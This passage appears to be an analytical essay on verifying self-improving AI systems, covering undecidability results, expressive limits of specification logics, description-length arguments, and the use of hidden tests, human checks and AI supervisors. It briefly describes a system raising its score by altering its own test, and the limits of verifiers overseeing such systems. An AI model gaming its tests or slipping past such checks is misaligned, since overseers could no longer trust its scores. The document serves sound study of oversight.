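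Lu also proves that better search could not have removed this difference. One target outputs 1 when the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1, so the right output for 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 is 1. Under the narrower permissions, the operation at the top of the tree has to be AND, which outputs 1 only if both halves do. The second half receives only 0s, and AND, OR and XOR all output 0 when all their inputs are 0, so every permitted program outputs 0. Anyone who claims that a specification language has fallen behind needs an argument of this kind, such as a Padoa pair, because repeated failure to find a definition is much weaker evidence.

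Lu also shows that moving a check from one part of the set-up to another doesn't change what the whole accepts. Suppose a robot must never carry a parcel heavier than 20 kilograms. The makers could have the loading system refuse heavy parcels, or let it load anything and have the verifier reject plans that include them. The same plans get through either way. To accept a task it couldn't accept before, a set-up must either admit a record of work that the old rules excluded or have a checker that passes a record the old checker would have failed. Taking a majority vote over 101 independent runs reduces a checker's error rate from at most a third to at most 0.4 per cent, but doesn't change the set of tasks it accepts.

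These results show why dictionary size and test scores can mislead anyone measuring the gap. A language's dictionary may double in size by gaining only abbreviations for things it could already express. If a system's test scores double, it may only be searching better, in which case it hasn't outgrown the language.

In the experiment, the narrower permissions reach 9 of 27 targets with four inputs, excluding 67 per cent, and 81 of 2,187 with eight inputs, excluding 96 per cent. The rule about which operations the agent may change is the same in both cases, but each extra operation triples the number of possible programs. A fixed rule can therefore cover a rapidly shrinking share of programs as they get larger. The agent isn't allowed to write the excluded programs, but Lu's verifier can still state and check every target at both sizes, so the experiment doesn't involve an inexpressible or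 undecidable requirement.

### Undecidable before and after the upgrade

The impossibility theorem in *The Self-Improvement Problem* is about undecidability. Moser and colleagues give a program a score of 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. One sentence is enough to state this requirement, so a richer vocabulary wouldn't help, but no procedure can work out the score of every program. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a verifier that judges one proposal at a time, their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute.

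They also show that some natural remedies fail. A verifier that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and may read the code that generates the list, still can't always succeed. A verifier that makes random choices can't be right at least two thirds of the time on every proposal. Keeping the verifier's code secret makes it harder for an attacker to construct a program on which the verifier fails, but such a program still exists.

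Guarantees return if the makers impose limits. Moser and colleagues use three:

- a limit on how long each proposed program may run
- a limit on the number of proposals
- a limit on how long the system may take to generate each one.

The verifier can then run every proposal and accept one that scores higher within the time allowed. The limits can differ between upgrades, as long as the verifier can calculate them beforehand. The guarantee covers only the score within those limits, and a system can raise that score while getting worse overall.

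A system that acts in the world, like the delivery robot, needs more restrictions, including a finite set of actions and observations with probabilities that the verifier can calculate. These restrictions remove the undecidability, but they require somebody to decide in advance what the robot can observe. If "about to step out" depends on something outside that set of observations, the verifier can calculate the robot's expected score exactly without taking it into account, so the specification gap remains.

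The theorem gives no reason to expect a growing gap, because it applies equally to the first version of a system and the fiftieth, provided that both can run arbitrary programs. Capability does affect how much computation the remedy requires. A verifier that runs 100 proposals for a million steps each needs 100 million steps. If later proposals must each run for a billion steps before their capabilities are evident, it needs 100 billion. More computing power would meet this requirement.

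Gumbau Mezquita considers whether a property survives a system's next change to itself. For certain kinds of change, no procedure can determine for every program whether its status (safe or unsafe) stays the same. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, since keeping the same status is a property of what a program computes. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the change removes all its answers except the one for input 0. The status changes for exactly those programs that used to answer every input, and no procedure can determine which programs those are.

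Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that there is no general way to tell whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after its next change. A lasting certificate would then be possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do. This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, because in the example, anyone who knows that a program answers every input also knows that the change will make it unsafe.

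The conclusion holds for some other changes. Suppose an upgrade replaces the robot's main route planner with one it had kept in reserve. We can't infer from the main planner always finishing that the reserve one will too, and no procedure can check this for every possible reserve planner. But the makers could accept only upgrades that come with a proof that the new planner always finishes. The system could then keep changing without losing this property, although it would miss some good upgrades. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes is a remedy, so the disagreement is over how much the restriction would reduce capability.

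### Limits of weak logics

One part of Gumbau Mezquita's paper does concern what a language can express. It draws on descriptive complexity, which studies how the logic needed to state a property relates to how hard the property is to check. First-order logic can't express reachability. A formula can state that the robot can get from the depot to a house by at most three streets, or thirty, but no single formula can state, for every map, that a route of some length exists.

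A richer logic fixes this by allowing repetition. You start with the depot, add every place one street away, then every place one street from those, and stop when nothing new appears. The house is reachable if it is in the final set. On finite structures with a fixed order on their elements, this logic can state exactly the properties that a computer can check in time that grows polynomially with the structure's size. If the repetition can remove items as well as add them, the logic can state everything that a computer can check with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists think some of those properties take far too long to check.

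Gumbau Mezquita argues that specifications for a self-improving system need at least this more powerful logic, which makes verifying them intractable. Verification in that logic is intractable in the worst case, but the paper asserts without proof that the specifications need it. Many requirements, including a speed limit, need only a weak logic. Reachability needs the same logic whether the robot is a simple machine or a highly capable planner. The gap between weak and strong logics depends on the requirement, and logicians already know how to close it. A more powerful logic would not help specify "about to step out", which needs a new basic term.

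The paper proves another limit, for a verifier that sees the system's behaviour on only some inputs. It calls this a "restricted observational vocabulary", but this differs from a specification gap, because the robot's verifier could watch every delivery the robot makes and still have no term for frightening a passer-by.

### New information from outside

Hegelich and colleagues use description length to prove a theorem about closed systems with a fixed starting state and a fixed rule for getting from each state to the next. They show that such a system cannot keep producing successors that each contain at least some minimum amount of information nobody could have computed from the earlier ones.

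The proof measures the information in the system's history in two ways. Suppose the starting state and rule together take 1,000,000 bits to write down, and each successor adds at least 1,000 bits of new information. After 2,000 upgrades, the history contains at least 2,000,000 bits. But running the original system for 2,000 steps reproduces the same history. Describing that procedure takes the original 1,000,000 bits, about 22 more for the number of steps, and a small constant for the program that runs the system. The history can't contain 2,000,000 bits and also have a description about half that long, so a closed system can't keep adding information at this rate.

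Hegelich and colleagues assume a continuing supply of new information and don't try to show that capable systems have one. They prove that if the supply exists, it doesn't come from a fixed, closed system. They list four things that could change to allow it: the system's language, its transition rules, the information it receives from outside and its description of itself. This list is too broad, because if the system's own fixed program determines how its language changes, running the program reproduces those changes too, and the same proof applies. Only something from outside the original description makes a difference. A delivery robot gets information from outside every time it takes a photograph, which can easily contain millions of bits.

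The theorem is about what a system can generate, so it doesn't settle what a language can express or what a verifier can decide. A fixed language could record a 2,000,000-bit history in full. The result is most relevant to the length of descriptions, since the total length of the history would have to grow at least in proportion to the number of upgrades. But a verifier usually has to describe only the current version, which Hegelich and colleagues note may be simpler than an earlier one because it can compress what it inherited.

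Novelty is sometimes only apparent. A short program can keep producing numbers that look random, so an observer who doesn't know the program sees something new at every step. Someone who counted a system's new concepts by how unfamiliar they looked could overestimate the gap in the same way.

### Whether re-description limits improvement

An upgrade can also make old descriptions of a system out of date. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, propose that this is what limits the speed of self-improvement. A program that improves a system works from a description of it, such as a list of the tasks it fails. Once the system changes, the list still describes the old version. They therefore expect describing the system again to take more effort than changing it. They call this a law, but say it would be refuted by a system that kept improving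 while relying on descriptions made before its own changes.

A system called MetaRSI-v1 applies this idea and improves an AI model in three ways. It generates training data from the model's past work, edits the prompts, memory and tools around the model, and trains the model itself. After any edit or training, it tests the model again before planning further improvements. For example, it cannot edit the tools and then train immediately, because the training data would come from the model's work with the old tools.

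Under equal budgets, MetaRSI-v1 raised a small open model's average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points, while the best fixed order of the same three methods raised it by 7.3. This is good evidence that choosing the order well matters, but little evidence for the claim about re-description. Tan and colleagues don't report a version that ignores the rule and works from outdated descriptions, or compare the resources needed to describe the model with those needed to change it. The gains shrank from 7.2 points in the second round to 1.4 in the fifth, but Tan and colleagues attribute this to the system drawing on a fixed store of ability. The claim about re-description is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

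If it is true, it affects the backlog, because the makers would have to recheck their existing terms after each upgrade as well as add new ones. An upgraded camera might, for example, apply "about to step out" differently. A language with 100 designated terms, each tested on 300 scenes, needs 30,000 labels per upgrade, and one with 175 terms needs 52,500. Unless the makers label faster, each term they add leaves them less time to add others.

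Finding new terms for a model is a separate task from retesting it. MetaRSI-v1 sorts failures with a fixed set of labels, such as one for declaring a task finished without checking the result. Tan and colleagues recognise that these labels won't be enough in the open physical world, where a system can fail because its model of the environment leaves something out. They propose a further component that would revise that model, and accept that each revision would outdate every earlier diagnosis. They would judge the component by how quickly it turned situations outside the model into ones the system could recognise and test. That rate is close to the capacity in the backlog table, and measuring it would provide some of the missing evidence, but they haven't built the component.

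### Help from the system itself

To double their capacity with every upgrade, the makers would probably need help from the system that is improving. In the table, doubling from 10 gives them a capacity of 80 by the fourth upgrade, which introduces 40 inexpressible concepts. If people can still check only 10 terms per upgrade, they have to trust the system on the other 30. This replaces a backlog of missing terms with a backlog of unchecked ones, which may be worse, because the makers know when a term is missing but can't tell without checking when one refers to the wrong concept.

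Systems can help to improve themselves. Tan and colleagues let six leading models edit their own prompts, memory and tools, with no other model involved. All six improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The scores came from hidden tests that the models couldn't alter. Tan and colleagues consider this essential, because if a system can change the test, a higher score could come from an easier test rather than better work. A system that proposes terms for its own specification is helping to write the test, so these results don't show that its proposals would be sound.

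Using other AI systems as supervisors might help, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to understand a very capable system must be about as capable itself, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. The proof assumes that every supervisor also keeps modifying itself. The makers could instead freeze a supervisor, but it would then be limited to the concepts it already had. They could also use a simple proof checker, which doesn't need to understand the system, but it can't judge whether a new term refers to the right people.

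People could make that decision themselves. The theorem in *The Self-Improvement Problem* doesn't apply to a verifier that consults a person, and Moser and colleagues treat this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated process. But the person may decide badly or too slowly. If 3 of the 40 new terms are wrong and people check 10 at random, they have a 41 per cent chance of missing all three. They could instead check the 10 terms where a mistake would do the most harm, but to choose those they would already need a rough understanding of all 40.
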